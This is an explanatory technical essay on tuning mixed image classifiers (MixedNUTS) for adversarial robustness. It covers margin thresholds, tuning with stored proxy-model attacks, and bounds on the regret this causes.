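# Tuning a mixed classifier on adversarial examples made for a different model

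## Mixed classifiers and why tuning them needs adversarial examples

A mixed classifier sorts inputs, usually images, into classes by averaging the outputs of two neural networks. The standard classifier is very accurate on ordinary images but very easy to fool. The robust classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary images but fewer on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a particular model. A few parameters set the balance between the two networks, and the designer has to choose them by measuring how the mixed classifier performs on adversarial examples.

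### Attacks and accuracy

Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, meaning inputs to which an attacker has deliberately made small changes so that a model gets them wrong. In the best-known case, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy produced this example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by attacking an image classifier called GoogLeNet. They moved each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example.

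That ceiling is the perturbation limit, written ε. The attacker may replace an image x with x + δ as long as no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so each colour value on the scale from 0 to 255 may change by at most 8. Without a limit the test would be pointless, because an attacker could replace the photograph of the panda with one of a gibbon.

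Tiny changes do so much damage because they add up across inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, and moved every input by ε in the direction that raises the output. The output then rises by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a limit of 8/255 allows a rise of about 96 times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the model's error changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, conjectured that an attacker who relies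 on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark today, combines four attacks.

A robust classifier is therefore scored on both clean accuracy, the share of untouched images it gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, and a weak attack overstates the model's robustness. Raising one score tends to lower the other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models and found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% under AutoAttack. The best standard model reaches 99.5% on clean images, while the most robust model in the comparison, at 75.28% under attack, reaches only 93.6%.

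In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. An attacker without that access can make adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they also fool the target, a property that *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls transferability. Attacks vary a good deal in how much of their effectiveness they keep when transferred. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the examples made against itself, but only 40.9% of those made against a network trained on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the examples made against itself and slightly more, 19.6%, of those made against the ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 model had 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack and 64% under transferred attacks.

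*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models and found no consistent relationship between a model's robustness and how well adversarial examples made on it transfer to other models. The correlation ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. For deepfake detectors, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether transferred examples exploit quirks of one model or weaknesses that many models share.

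### Logits, softmax and the confidence margin

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits are 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The confidence margin is the probability of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up, which is 0.73 here.

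Doubling all three logits leaves the answer at "cat" but raises the margin to 0.96. The larger margin makes no difference when a model is used alone, but it matters in a mixture because the margin determines how much the other model has to contribute to overturn the answer.

Attackers can also target the margin. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an earlier attack, by Galil and El-Yaniv, that keeps an image classifier's answers fixed while lowering its confidence in the correct ones. Such an attack would barely change a single model's robust accuracy, but it could make a mixture fail. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), whose mixed classifier is the central case here, defines the minimum-margin perturbation as the allowed δ that makes a given model's margin at a given input as small as possible. It measures the margin relative to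 the class predicted for the untouched image, so a negative minimum means that the attacker has changed the answer. In practice nobody computes this perturbation exactly; a real attack finds a small margin, but the true minimum may be smaller.

### The mixing formula and the margin threshold

Write g(i) for the probability that the standard classifier gives to class i, and h(i) for the probability from the robust classifier. The mixture proposed by Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, gives class i the probability

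(1 − α) · g(i) + α · h(i)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the robust classifier. (They then take a logarithm, so that the output can stand in for ordinary logits. This does not change which class comes first.)

How confident must the robust classifier be for its answer to survive? Let y be the class it picks, and m its margin. The mixture's lead for y over some other class i is

(1 − α) · [g(y) − g(i)] + α · [h(y) − h(i)]

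The second bracket is at least m, by the definition of the margin. The first bracket can fall as low as −1, which happens when an attack drives the standard classifier to put all its probability on the wrong class i. The lead is therefore at least αm − (1 − α), and y stays on top, or at worst ties, whenever αm ≥ 1 − α. Dividing by α gives the margin threshold:

m ≥ (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the robust classifier gives cat 0.60, dog 0.30 and ship 0.10, its margin is 0.30. If the fooled standard classifier gives dog probability 1, the mixture has 0.48 for cat and 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44 for dog, so it still correctly predicts cat. If the robust probabilities for cat and dog are instead 0.55 and 0.35, the margin is 0.20 and the mixture predicts dog, by 0.48 to 0.44. With α = 0.986, the value that Bai and colleagues selected for MixedNUTS on the 100-class benchmark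 CIFAR-100, the threshold drops to 0.014/0.986, or about 0.0142. At α = 0.5 the threshold is 1, so the robust classifier must be completely certain. Below one half no margin is enough, which is why designers keep α between one half and one.

To guarantee robustness against an attacker, the margin must clear the threshold at every allowed perturbation of the image. Then nothing the attacker does to the standard classifier can change the mixture's answer. Bai and colleagues also show that the bound is tight, meaning that no lower threshold is safe when nothing is known about the standard classifier under attack. The threshold can still be stricter than necessary for an individual image. If the standard classifier picks a wrong class that is not the robust classifier's runner-up, the robust classifier favors the correct class over that one by more than m, so the mixture may still be correct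 with a margin below the threshold.

The proof also shows why the formula averages probabilities rather than logits. A fooled standard classifier can add at most 1 − α to the probability of a wrong class. If the formula averaged logits, which are unbounded, a single very large one could outweigh the robust classifier at almost any weight.

### Why mixing can work at all

So far the arithmetic gives only a reason to make α large, and α = 1 would trivially satisfy it by discarding the standard classifier. The standard classifier is kept because it can correct the robust one's mistakes on clean images. By the same inequality, if the standard classifier is certain of the true class and that class is the robust classifier's runner-up, the correction succeeds when the robust classifier's margin is below (1 − α)/α. A designer therefore wants the robust classifier's margin to be above this threshold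 when it is right under attack and below it when it is wrong on clean images.

Robust classifiers often behave this way. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) measured the margins of two small networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, attacking each with 20-step PGD. The mean margins were as follows.

| | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Attacked, right | Attacked, wrong |
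|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Robust classifier | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The two most important means are the robust classifier's 0.768 on attacked images it classified correctly and its 0.434 on clean images it misclassified. The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378, because a minority of hesitant correct answers lowers the first mean and a minority of confident mistakes raises the second. At α = 0.65, the threshold is about 0.54. The typical correct answer under attack is well above it, while the typical clean mistake is below it and can be corrected. At α = 0.8, the threshold of 0.25 would protect more of the correct answers, but the typical clean mistake would also be above it and would remain uncorrected.

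The robust classifier's margin on attacked images that it got wrong, 0.635, is uncomfortably close to 0.768, but this matters less than it might seem because the robust classifier already favors a wrong class on those images. The standard classifier's margins look worse. When it is wrong under attack, it is almost certain, and more confident than when it is right on clean images. This puts it very near the worst case assumed in the proof.

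Two small networks alone would be weak evidence for a general rule. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models with standard counterparts of the same architecture. The robust models were consistently less over-confident, while the standard models under PGD attack were more confident when wrong than when right. Bai and colleagues checked a varied set of robust models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Every model had a higher median margin on correct answers than on wrong ones, for both clean and attacked images. They call this the benign confidence property.

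This regularity has been observed, but the definition of robustness doesn't guarantee it. The adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues had an average confidence of 81.4% on the adversarial examples that fooled it. Grabinski and colleagues found that, on attacks unlike those seen in training, the confidence of robust models predicted their errors about as poorly as that of standard models. A mixed classifier that relies on the margin has the same weakness.

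When the property holds, the gain can be large. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues combined a standard classifier with 91.38% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy with a robust classifier that scored 75.22% and 42.67%. The result, MixedNUTS, scored 83.08% and 41.80%, which is 7.86 points higher than the robust classifier on clean images and 0.87 points lower under attack. MixedNUTS first reshapes the robust classifier's logits to shrink the margins of low-confidence answers, so some of them can still be corrected even with a threshold as low as 0.0142.

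In Bunzel's comparison, too, the robust CIFAR-10 model that loses the least clean accuracy is a mixed classifier. Its clean accuracy is 4.27 percentage points lower than that of the best standard model. Bunzel attributes this gap to MixedNUTS, but it corresponds to the 95.23% clean accuracy of the earlier adaptive-smoothing system rather than the 95.19% of MixedNUTS.

### The circularity

Tuning a mixed classifier means choosing α, along with any parameters that reshape the logits, to maximize clean accuracy while keeping robust accuracy at or above a target. Robust accuracy is harder to compute than clean accuracy because the attacked images change with each candidate setting, while the clean images stay the same.

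Mądry and colleagues put the general difficulty into one formula. With θ for a model's parameters and L for its error on an image x with label y, robust training looks for

min over θ of the average, over the data, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker responds to each θ separately, and the best response to one θ may not be the best response to another. The tuning problem in *MixedNUTS* has the same structure. Its robustness constraint uses the minimum-margin perturbation of the mixed classifier that the candidate parameters define, so changing the parameters changes the model and the perturbed images that lower its margin most.

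Bai and colleagues observed this in their adaptive-smoothing experiments. They attacked a mixture at many values of α, saved the resulting images and ran each component on them separately. The robust classifier did better on the saved images for values of α up to 0.9967. Above that, the standard classifier did better, because the attack targeted the robust one almost entirely and its perturbations did little harm to the standard one.

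They also held the two networks fixed, varied α and compared accuracy on images made against the robust classifier alone with accuracy on images made against the mixture. As α rose, accuracy fell on the first kind but rose on the second, climbing quickly from near zero to more than 30% around α = 0.5. A designer who had only the first kind would conclude that moving weight to the standard classifier improves robustness, and would end up with a system that a direct attack defeats almost every time.

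The designer needs the worst perturbations to choose the parameters, but which perturbations are worst depends on the parameters. Finding them separately for each candidate setting would avoid this circularity, but would require a full attack every time.

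## Replacing many attacks with one

Bai and colleagues had 512 parameter settings of MixedNUTS to compare. A strong attack on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images took them 3,752 seconds on one graphics card, so running a fresh attack for each setting would have taken about 22 days. On ImageNet, where the same attack takes 10,172 seconds, it would have taken about 60 days. They instead attacked one proxy model once and used the stored results to evaluate all 512 settings. This takes about an hour on CIFAR-100 and just under three hours on ImageNet, plus less than ten seconds on a laptop for the comparison.

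The shortcut takes little compute because the tuned parameters act on the robust classifier's logits, not inside a neural network. Once the logits for an attacked image are saved, testing another setting takes a little arithmetic and no further pass through the network. The stored logits leave out only how the attacker would respond to the new setting.

### The transformation

MixedNUTS keeps nothing from the standard classifier except its predicted class, which receives probability 1. The standard classifier's margin is therefore always 1, whether it is right or wrong. The robust classifier's logits go through five steps, with three tunable numbers c, p and s:

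1. Normalise: subtract the mean of the image's logits and divide by their standard deviation.
2. Shift: add c, which is negative in all three main models.
3. Clamp: apply GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero.
4. Raise the result to the power p, keeping its sign.
5. Multiply by s.

If z is a class's normalised logit and u = GELU(z + c), its new logit is

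s · |u|^p · sign(u)

The softmax of these new logits gives the probabilities of the transformed robust classifier.

Normalisation alone changes which answers look confident. Bai and colleagues compare the logits (0.9, 1, 1.1) with (−2, 1, 1.1). Before normalisation the margins are about 0.035 and 0.049, so the first answer is slightly less confident. Normalisation stretches the first set and compresses the second, and the margins become about 0.51 and 0.03. The second pattern, in which two classes have similar logits far above the rest, is probably more common when the classifier is wrong, so normalisation tends to help. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation from only the 250 highest logits, because the hundreds of very unlikely classes would otherwise largely determine both.

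The remaining steps widen the difference much further. With the tuned values for CIFAR-100 (c = −2.14, p = 3.57 and s = 0.612), a normalised logit of 2 becomes almost 0, 3 becomes 0.16, 4 becomes 5.0 and 5 becomes 26. If the other 99 classes end up near zero, a leading class with a normalised logit of 3 has a margin of about 0.002 after the transformation. This is well below the threshold of 0.0142, so the standard classifier can change the prediction. With a logit of 4, the margin is about 0.60 and the standard classifier can't change it.

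The clamp has little effect on the best objective. On CIFAR-100, the best value was 0.500 with GELU and 0.504 with no clamp, and on CIFAR-10 the two were equal to three decimals. Without the clamp, however, the search selected exponents of 10.5 and 9.14, which are large enough to risk numerical problems. With GELU, the exponents were 3.57 and 4.00.

### From the ideal problem to the stored examples

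Bai and colleagues begin with the problem a designer would like to solve, which they number (2). It asks for the transformation and the α that

maximise the mixed classifier's clean accuracy,
subject to its robust accuracy being at least r.

Robust accuracy here means accuracy under the mixed classifier's own minimum-margin perturbations. The paper replaces this problem with easier ones, (3), (6) and (7), and two of the three steps use a different model.

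| Problem | Model whose answers or margins count | Model the perturbations target | Model that selects the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2) | Mixed classifier | Mixed classifier | None; all images count |
| (3) and (6) | Transformed robust classifier | Transformed robust classifier | Transformed robust classifier |
| (7) | Transformed robust classifier | Proxy model | Proxy model |

Problem (3) removes the mixed classifier by using the margin threshold (1 − α)/α. It asks for the transformation and the α that

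minimise the share of the robust classifier's clean mistakes with a margin at or above the threshold,
subject to at least a share β of its correct answers under attack keeping a minimum margin at or above the threshold.

The retention target β is the share of the robust classifier's robustness that the mixture should keep. Bai and colleagues set it to 98.5% for the two CIFAR benchmarks and 99.0% for ImageNet.

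As a measure of robustness, (3) is conservative. It counts an attacked image as a failure if some perturbation brings the robust classifier's margin below the threshold, even if the standard classifier and the mixture both still classify the perturbed image correctly.

Theorem 4.3 guarantees that every solution of (3) meets the robustness constraint of (2) if two conditions hold. The first is that the transformation never changes the robust classifier's predicted class (Assumption 4.2 in the paper). The second is that β is at least r divided by the robust classifier's own robust accuracy. For example, a designer who starts from a robust accuracy of 42.67% and sets β to 98.5% should end up with at least 42.03%.

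Theorem 4.4 deals with clean accuracy and needs two other conditions. One, Assumption 4.1, is that the standard classifier is right on every clean image that the robust classifier gets right. The other is that the robust classifier's margin is independent of whether the standard classifier is right. Write J for the share that (3) minimises, a(h) for the robust classifier's clean accuracy and a(g) for the standard classifier's. The mixture's clean accuracy is then

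a(h) + (1 − J) · [a(g) − a(h)]

so lowering J is the same as raising clean accuracy. The tuned CIFAR-100 model gives a way to check this. Its J was 50.0% on the stored examples, and the formula predicts 75.22 + 0.5 × 16.16 = 83.30%. The measured clean accuracy was 83.08%.

The proof of Theorem 4.4 assumes that the mixture corrects a mistake below the threshold whenever the standard classifier is right. This is exact only if the robust classifier ranks the true class second; if it ranks lower, the mixture can remain wrong. In such cases, (3) slightly overestimates clean accuracy, not robustness. The 0.22-point shortfall is consistent with this, although small violations of the two conditions could also produce it.

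Such violations do limited damage. If the standard classifier is occasionally wrong where the robust one is right, the chosen parameters may be slightly suboptimal, but the robustness constraint still holds. If the independence condition fails, the designer can count only the robust classifier's mistakes on inputs that the standard classifier gets right. The tuning then depends on the standard classifier. The original form of (3) does not involve that classifier, so the designer can swap in a better one without tuning again.

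Problem (6) keeps the same model but narrows the search from every possible transformation to the family defined by s, p and c. The search may miss a better transformation outside that family, but narrowing it does not distort the evaluation of those inside.

Problem (6) still requires new minimum-margin perturbations for every setting of s, p and c, because each setting gives a different transformed classifier. Problem (7) instead computes perturbations once, for a proxy model, and reuses them for every setting. The proxy is the robust classifier with its logits normalised and nothing else changed. This can overestimate robustness, because a perturbation made for the proxy cannot give the transformed classifier a lower margin than that classifier's own minimum-margin perturbation.

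Bai and colleagues expected the mismatch to be harmless. They argued that the transformation generally preserves the predicted class, so the proxy and the transformed classifier should have very similar accuracy and very similar minimum-margin perturbations. Similar accuracy does follow, but similar perturbations do not, because two models can predict the same class for every input and still have different minimum-margin perturbations. The pair of logit vectors above swapped order under normalisation alone, and the later steps distort the scale far more. When Bai and colleagues redid the attack on the tuned CIFAR-100 model, the objective rose from 50.0% to 66.7%.

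The final accuracies are also a little lower than Theorem 4.3 would allow for an exact solution of (3). Multiplying β by the robust classifier's robust accuracy gives lower bounds of 70.00% on CIFAR-10, 42.03% on CIFAR-100 and 58.96% on ImageNet. The measured accuracies were 69.71%, 41.80% and 58.50%. The borrowed perturbations are an obvious possible cause. Another is that Bai and colleagues tuned on 1,000 images but evaluated on 5,000 or 10,000, with a fuller attack than in tuning.

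Problem (7) also uses the proxy model to select the images: those the proxy misclassifies when clean and those it classifies correctly under attack. If the transformation never changes the predicted class, this substitution has no effect, because both models misclassify the same clean images and the same attacks can defeat them. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so it can occasionally reorder classes, but this rarely matters. The transformation lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.27% to 93.25% and left it unchanged on the other two benchmarks. Under attack, accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images was 42.9% for the proxy and 43.3% for the transformed classifier, a difference of four images. A designer can check whether the transformation preserves predicted classes by comparing clean accuracy before and after it, and restrict the range of s, p and c if accuracy falls.

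### An attack that keeps its failures

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which tests whether an attacker can change a model's answer. It combines two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with FAB and the gradient-free Square attack. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks changes the predicted class.

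That design suits the measurement of robust accuracy, but it cannot supply the examples for (7). The released program returns no perturbed image when the attack fails. The constraint in (7) needs those images because it depends on how confident the robust classifier remains when it is still right.

Bai and colleagues therefore modified the two APGD attacks to record the margin at every step and return the perturbation with the smallest margin found by either attack. They call the result minimum-margin AutoAttack. They left out FAB and Square, which are much slower and rarely defeated a robust classifier on an image where APGD had failed, but included them in the final evaluation of the mixture.

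Even this attack minimises the margin only indirectly, because each APGD run tries to increase one of AutoAttack's loss functions. One is cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. The other is based on differences between logits. In its simplest form, it divides the gap between the logits of the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Increasing either loss will usually lower the margin, but the smallest margin the run records may still be above the true minimum, which adds a second, probably smaller, source of optimism.

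The attack is slow because it takes many steps. In Croce and Hein's standard settings, the cross-entropy version runs for 100 iterations, and the other version runs for 100 iterations against each of nine wrong classes. Together they require up to 1,000 gradient computations per image.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

Bai and colleagues solve (7) with a short grid search, Algorithm 1:

- **Line 1.** Run the proxy model on the clean images and save the logits of those it gets wrong.
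- **Line 2.** Run minimum-margin AutoAttack on the proxy and save the logits of the attacked images it still gets right.
- **Line 3.** List candidate values for s, p and c. Eight of each give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 settings.
- **Lines 4 to 6.** Start three nested loops, which visit every setting.
- **Line 7.** Apply the setting's transformation to the attacked logits from line 2.
- **Line 8.** Compute the resulting margins.
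- **Line 9.** Store q, the bottom (1 − β) quantile of those margins.
- **Line 10.** Record the share of clean mistakes from line 1 whose margin, after the same transformation, is at least q. This is the surrogate objective.
- **Lines 11 to 13.** Close the loops.
- **Line 14.** Pick the setting with the lowest surrogate objective.
- **Line 15.** Set α to 1/(1 + q).
- **Line 16.** Return s, p, c and α.

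Line 9 removes the need to search over α. With β at 98.5%, it sorts the attacked margins and finds the value q that 1.5% of them fall below. Setting the margin threshold, (1 − α)/α, equal to q keeps the other 98.5% of the attacked answers safe and meets the constraint exactly. Solving for α gives line 15. On CIFAR-100, q was about 0.0142, which gives α = 0.986.

Meeting the constraint exactly is also the best choice. If more than 98.5% of the answers were safe, the designer could lower α a little, which would raise the threshold and let the standard classifier correct more mistakes on clean inputs.

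Changing β affects only the quantile, so the designer can reuse the stored logits and rerun the search in seconds. Bai and colleagues varied β between 0 and 1 to plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The quantile q, which sets the mixture's weight α, depends on very few images. About 43% of the 1,000 attacked CIFAR-100 images are still classified correctly, so the bottom 1.5% by margin is six or seven images. If an attack aimed at the transformed classifier could lower the margins of just these images, q would be too high and α too low.

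Bai and colleagues tested how far they could reduce the number of tuning images, evaluating each result on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images.

| Images used for tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.8% | 41.6% |
| 300 | 83.0% | 41.5% |
| 100 | 85.1% | 39.5% |

With 300 images the result barely changed, and the attack would take roughly 19 minutes instead of an hour. With 100 images the mixture shifted towards clean accuracy and lost two points of robustness. Only about 43 of those 100 images would survive the attack, and 1.5% of 43 is less than one image, so the quantile depends on the lowest one or two margins in the sample. These will often be higher than the true 1.5% quantile, which would push α down, consistent with the observed shift.

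The grid is coarse, with eight values per parameter, but this seems to matter little on CIFAR-100, where the objective changes smoothly and several quite different settings come close to the best one. On CIFAR-10, the search chose s = 5.00, c = −1.10 and p = 4.00, each at the edge of its range, so a better setting may lie outside the grid. However, Bai and colleagues warn against very large exponents because they can make the computation unstable.

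### Choosing the proxy model and the images

The robust classifier with normalised logits is a natural proxy. It almost always gives the same answers as every candidate, and it is not biased towards any particular s, p or c. It is also easier to attack than a transformed classifier, because the clamp is nearly flat around zero and gradients there give an attacker little guidance.

The attack needs the robust classifier's gradients, but the standard classifier can remain a black box. This was no obstacle in the main experiments because Bai and colleagues took all their robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. For a robust classifier whose gradients are unavailable, they suggest modifying a gradient-free attack such as Square to track margins. This preserves the proxy but probably finds higher margins than a gradient attack would, which makes the tuning more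 optimistic.

Bai and colleagues also suggest tuning on a similar public model and carrying the parameters over. To see whether this could work, they ran Algorithm 1 separately on three robust CIFAR-10 models. The search gave s = 5.0 and c = −1.1 for all three, and p = 4.0 for two of them and 2.71 for the third. But the shared values of s and c are the limits of the grid used in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, so a wider search might have given the models different values. The comparison also leaves out α, which depends on a few low margins and may transfer less well than the shape of the transformation.

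The remaining option is an educated guess at the parameters, which Bai and colleagues chose by hand in their early prototypes. However, applying GELU without tuning gains little. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, it gave 77.9% clean and 40.4% robust accuracy, compared with 77.6% and 39.9% with no nonlinear transformation. The tuned version reached 82.8% and 41.6%.

The tuning images should be ones that the robust classifier was not trained on. In the adaptive-smoothing work by Bai and colleagues, a small robust network under a 10-step PGD attack correctly classified 93.01% of its CIFAR-10 training images but only 45.55% of the test images. They were training an additional network to choose α for each image. When an attack on test images targets the robust classifier, the standard classifier does better, so the additional network should learn to switch to it. But the two classifiers did about equally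 well on the training images, so training on those images did not teach the network to switch.

Algorithm 1 would have a different form of the same problem on training images. The robust classifier would probably keep unusually high margins under attack because it was trained on those images. The quantile in line 9 would then be too high, and α would be too low for new images.

Bai and colleagues avoided this by tuning MixedNUTS on 1,000 images from each benchmark's evaluation set. The parameters might then fit those images too closely, so the researchers compared accuracy on the tuning images with accuracy on the rest of the set.

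| Benchmark | Clean, tuning images | Clean, other images | Attacked, tuning images | Attacked, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.20% | 95.18% | 69.20% | 69.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.80% | 83.11% | 41.60% | 41.82% |
| ImageNet | 82.60% | 81.20% | 60.80% | 57.93% |

The mixture shows no sign of overfitting on the CIFAR benchmarks, as one would expect with only four parameters. On ImageNet, its accuracy under attack is 2.87 points lower on the other images than on those used for tuning. Bai and colleagues attribute this to chance, since the evaluation set has only five images for each of the 1,000 classes. That is plausible, but the published ImageNet figure of 58.50% includes the tuning images, so 57.93% is the better estimate for images not used for tuning.

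## Which way the error runs and how large it can be

Algorithm 1 evaluates each setting of s, p and c on examples made for the proxy model, which makes every setting look at least as good as it is. For a setting θ, S(θ) is the surrogate objective and T(θ) is the re-attacked objective, found with an exact attack. Both measure the percentage of the robust classifier's clean mistakes that are too confident for the standard classifier to correct, so lower is better. For every θ, S(θ) ≤ T(θ).

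### Why the surrogate objective is too low

On any image, a perturbation made for the proxy cannot push the transformed robust classifier's margin below that classifier's own minimum. Replacing the stored margins with the true minimum margins therefore lowers some of them and raises none, so their bottom 1.5% quantile falls or stays the same. That quantile is the margin threshold, and lowering it cannot reduce the number of clean mistakes with margins at or above it. Hence S(θ) ≤ T(θ).

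Suppose there are ten attacked images and the retention target is 90%, so one margin may fall below the threshold. If the two lowest stored margins are 0.05 and 0.20, the threshold is 0.20. Suppose the robust classifier makes five clean mistakes, with margins of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.25. Only the last reaches the threshold, so S is 20%. If a new attack lowers the second margin from 0.20 to 0.10, the threshold drops to 0.10, three of the five mistakes reach it, and T is 60%.

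T describes the mixture after α is raised, here from 0.83 to 0.91, to meet the retention target again. A designer who deploys the original α keeps the clean accuracy that S predicts but loses robustness, because only eight of the ten margins now reach 0.20. The same error can therefore reduce either clean accuracy or robustness, depending on whether the designer raises α.

The proof holds even if the attack on the proxy is weak. An unchanged image counts as an allowed perturbation, and storing it would only lower S. But S and T must use the same images. If a new attack changes the answer on an image where the old attack failed, that image must stay in the list with a negative margin, because dropping it would remove a low number and could raise the quantile.

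In practice T comes from a real attack, which may do worse than the stored examples. Mądry and colleagues ran a one-step attack directly on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which reduced its accuracy to 32.7%. Examples made with seven-step PGD on an independently trained copy reduced it to 0.0%. A designer can ensure that the measured T is never below S by testing both the new and the stored perturbation on each image and keeping the one with the lower margin.

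### A limit on the regret

The inequality also limits how much a poor choice of setting can cost. Call the setting with the lowest S "chosen" and the setting with the lowest T "best". Algorithm 1 finds only the chosen one. Two facts connect them:

S(chosen) ≤ S(best), because tuning picked the lowest S;
S(best) ≤ T(best), because S is never above T.

Together they give S(chosen) ≤ T(best). The regret is T(chosen) − T(best), so

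regret ≤ T(chosen) − S(chosen)

The right-hand side is the objective gap at the chosen setting. The designer already has S(chosen) and can get T(chosen) from one new attack, so they can tell how far the chosen setting could be from the best one without having to find the best one.

Here is an invented example with two settings.

| | S | T | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 50 | 67 | 17 |
| Setting 2 | 55 | 58 | 3 |

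Tuning selects setting 1 because its objective is lower, at 50 compared with 55 for setting 2. Under a new attack, setting 1 rises to 67 and setting 2 to 58, so setting 2 is better and the regret is 9 points. A designer who re-attacks only setting 1 knows that the regret is at most 17 points, the difference between 67 and 50. With the CIFAR-100 networks in MixedNUTS, each point of the objective corresponds to about 0.16 points of clean accuracy. The regret would then be about 1.5 points of clean accuracy, and the upper bound would be 2.7.

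The designer can tighten the bound without running another attack. If setting 1 is not the best, the best setting's T is at least 55, the lowest S among the other settings, so the regret is at most 67 − 55 = 12. Any setting with an S of 67 or more cannot beat setting 1. The bound tightens less on a fine grid, where the runner-up's S is usually close to the winner's.

For the tuned CIFAR-100 model, where the objective rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, the bound is 16.7 points. It covers only the 512 settings on the grid, and a better setting may lie between or beyond them. The bound also depends on the new attack. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two of AutoAttack's component attacks for longer than usual on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet images. The attacks often found their best perturbation only after the default stopping point.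 An attack that stops early gives too low a T, and the bound computed from that T may also be too low.

Researchers in stochastic programming, the study of decisions whose costs depend on chance, use almost the same argument. They want the decision with the lowest expected cost but often can't calculate that cost exactly, so they draw a random sample of scenarios and minimise the average cost over it. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved that this sample minimum is, on average, no higher than the true minimum. This is because the sample minimum is never higher than the truly best decision's cost on the same sample, which on average equals the true minimum. Subtracting the sample minimum from a candidate's estimated cost therefore gives an upper bound, up to sampling error, on how much the candidate's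 expected cost exceeds the true minimum.

Bayraksan and Morton (2009), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, give an example in which every decision has an expected cost of zero. The decision is a number x between −1 and 1, and its cost is x times a random number with mean zero. In any sample, the random numbers average slightly above or below zero, so the optimiser picks x = −1 or x = 1, whichever makes the average cost negative. With 100 draws, the apparent minimum is about −0.08 on average. The bias shrinks as the sample grows.

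More images would not remove the bias in S, because each new image would come with a perturbation made for the proxy. In this respect S is closer to what Bayraksan and Morton call a relaxation. A relaxation is a version of a problem with looser constraints, so its optimum is always at least as good as the original's. Problem (7) is looser than problem (6) because it limits the attacker to one stored perturbation per image. The inequality S ≤ T therefore holds on any given set of images, not just on average.

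Mak and colleagues also recommend using the same random draws to evaluate the candidate and to compute the bound, which rules out a negative gap and usually reduces the noise. For a mixed classifier, this means re-attacking the images used for tuning. If T came from different images, some of the difference between S and T could arise because one set of images was harder than the other.

### Why tuning favours settings with large gaps

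A setting can have a low S because its T is low or because its gap is large, and Algorithm 1 has no way to tell these apart. The chosen setting's gap is therefore always at least as large as the best setting's. Since S = T − gap, the inequality S(chosen) ≤ S(best) rearranges to

gap(chosen) − gap(best) ≥ T(chosen) − T(best) = regret

In the example, the gaps differ by 14 points and the regret is 9 points. The gap at the chosen setting is also a poor estimate of the gap at a typical setting, because a large gap makes a setting more likely to be chosen.

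Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in business decisions. An analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is correct on average, because an overestimated option is more likely to be picked. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest case, in which all the options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

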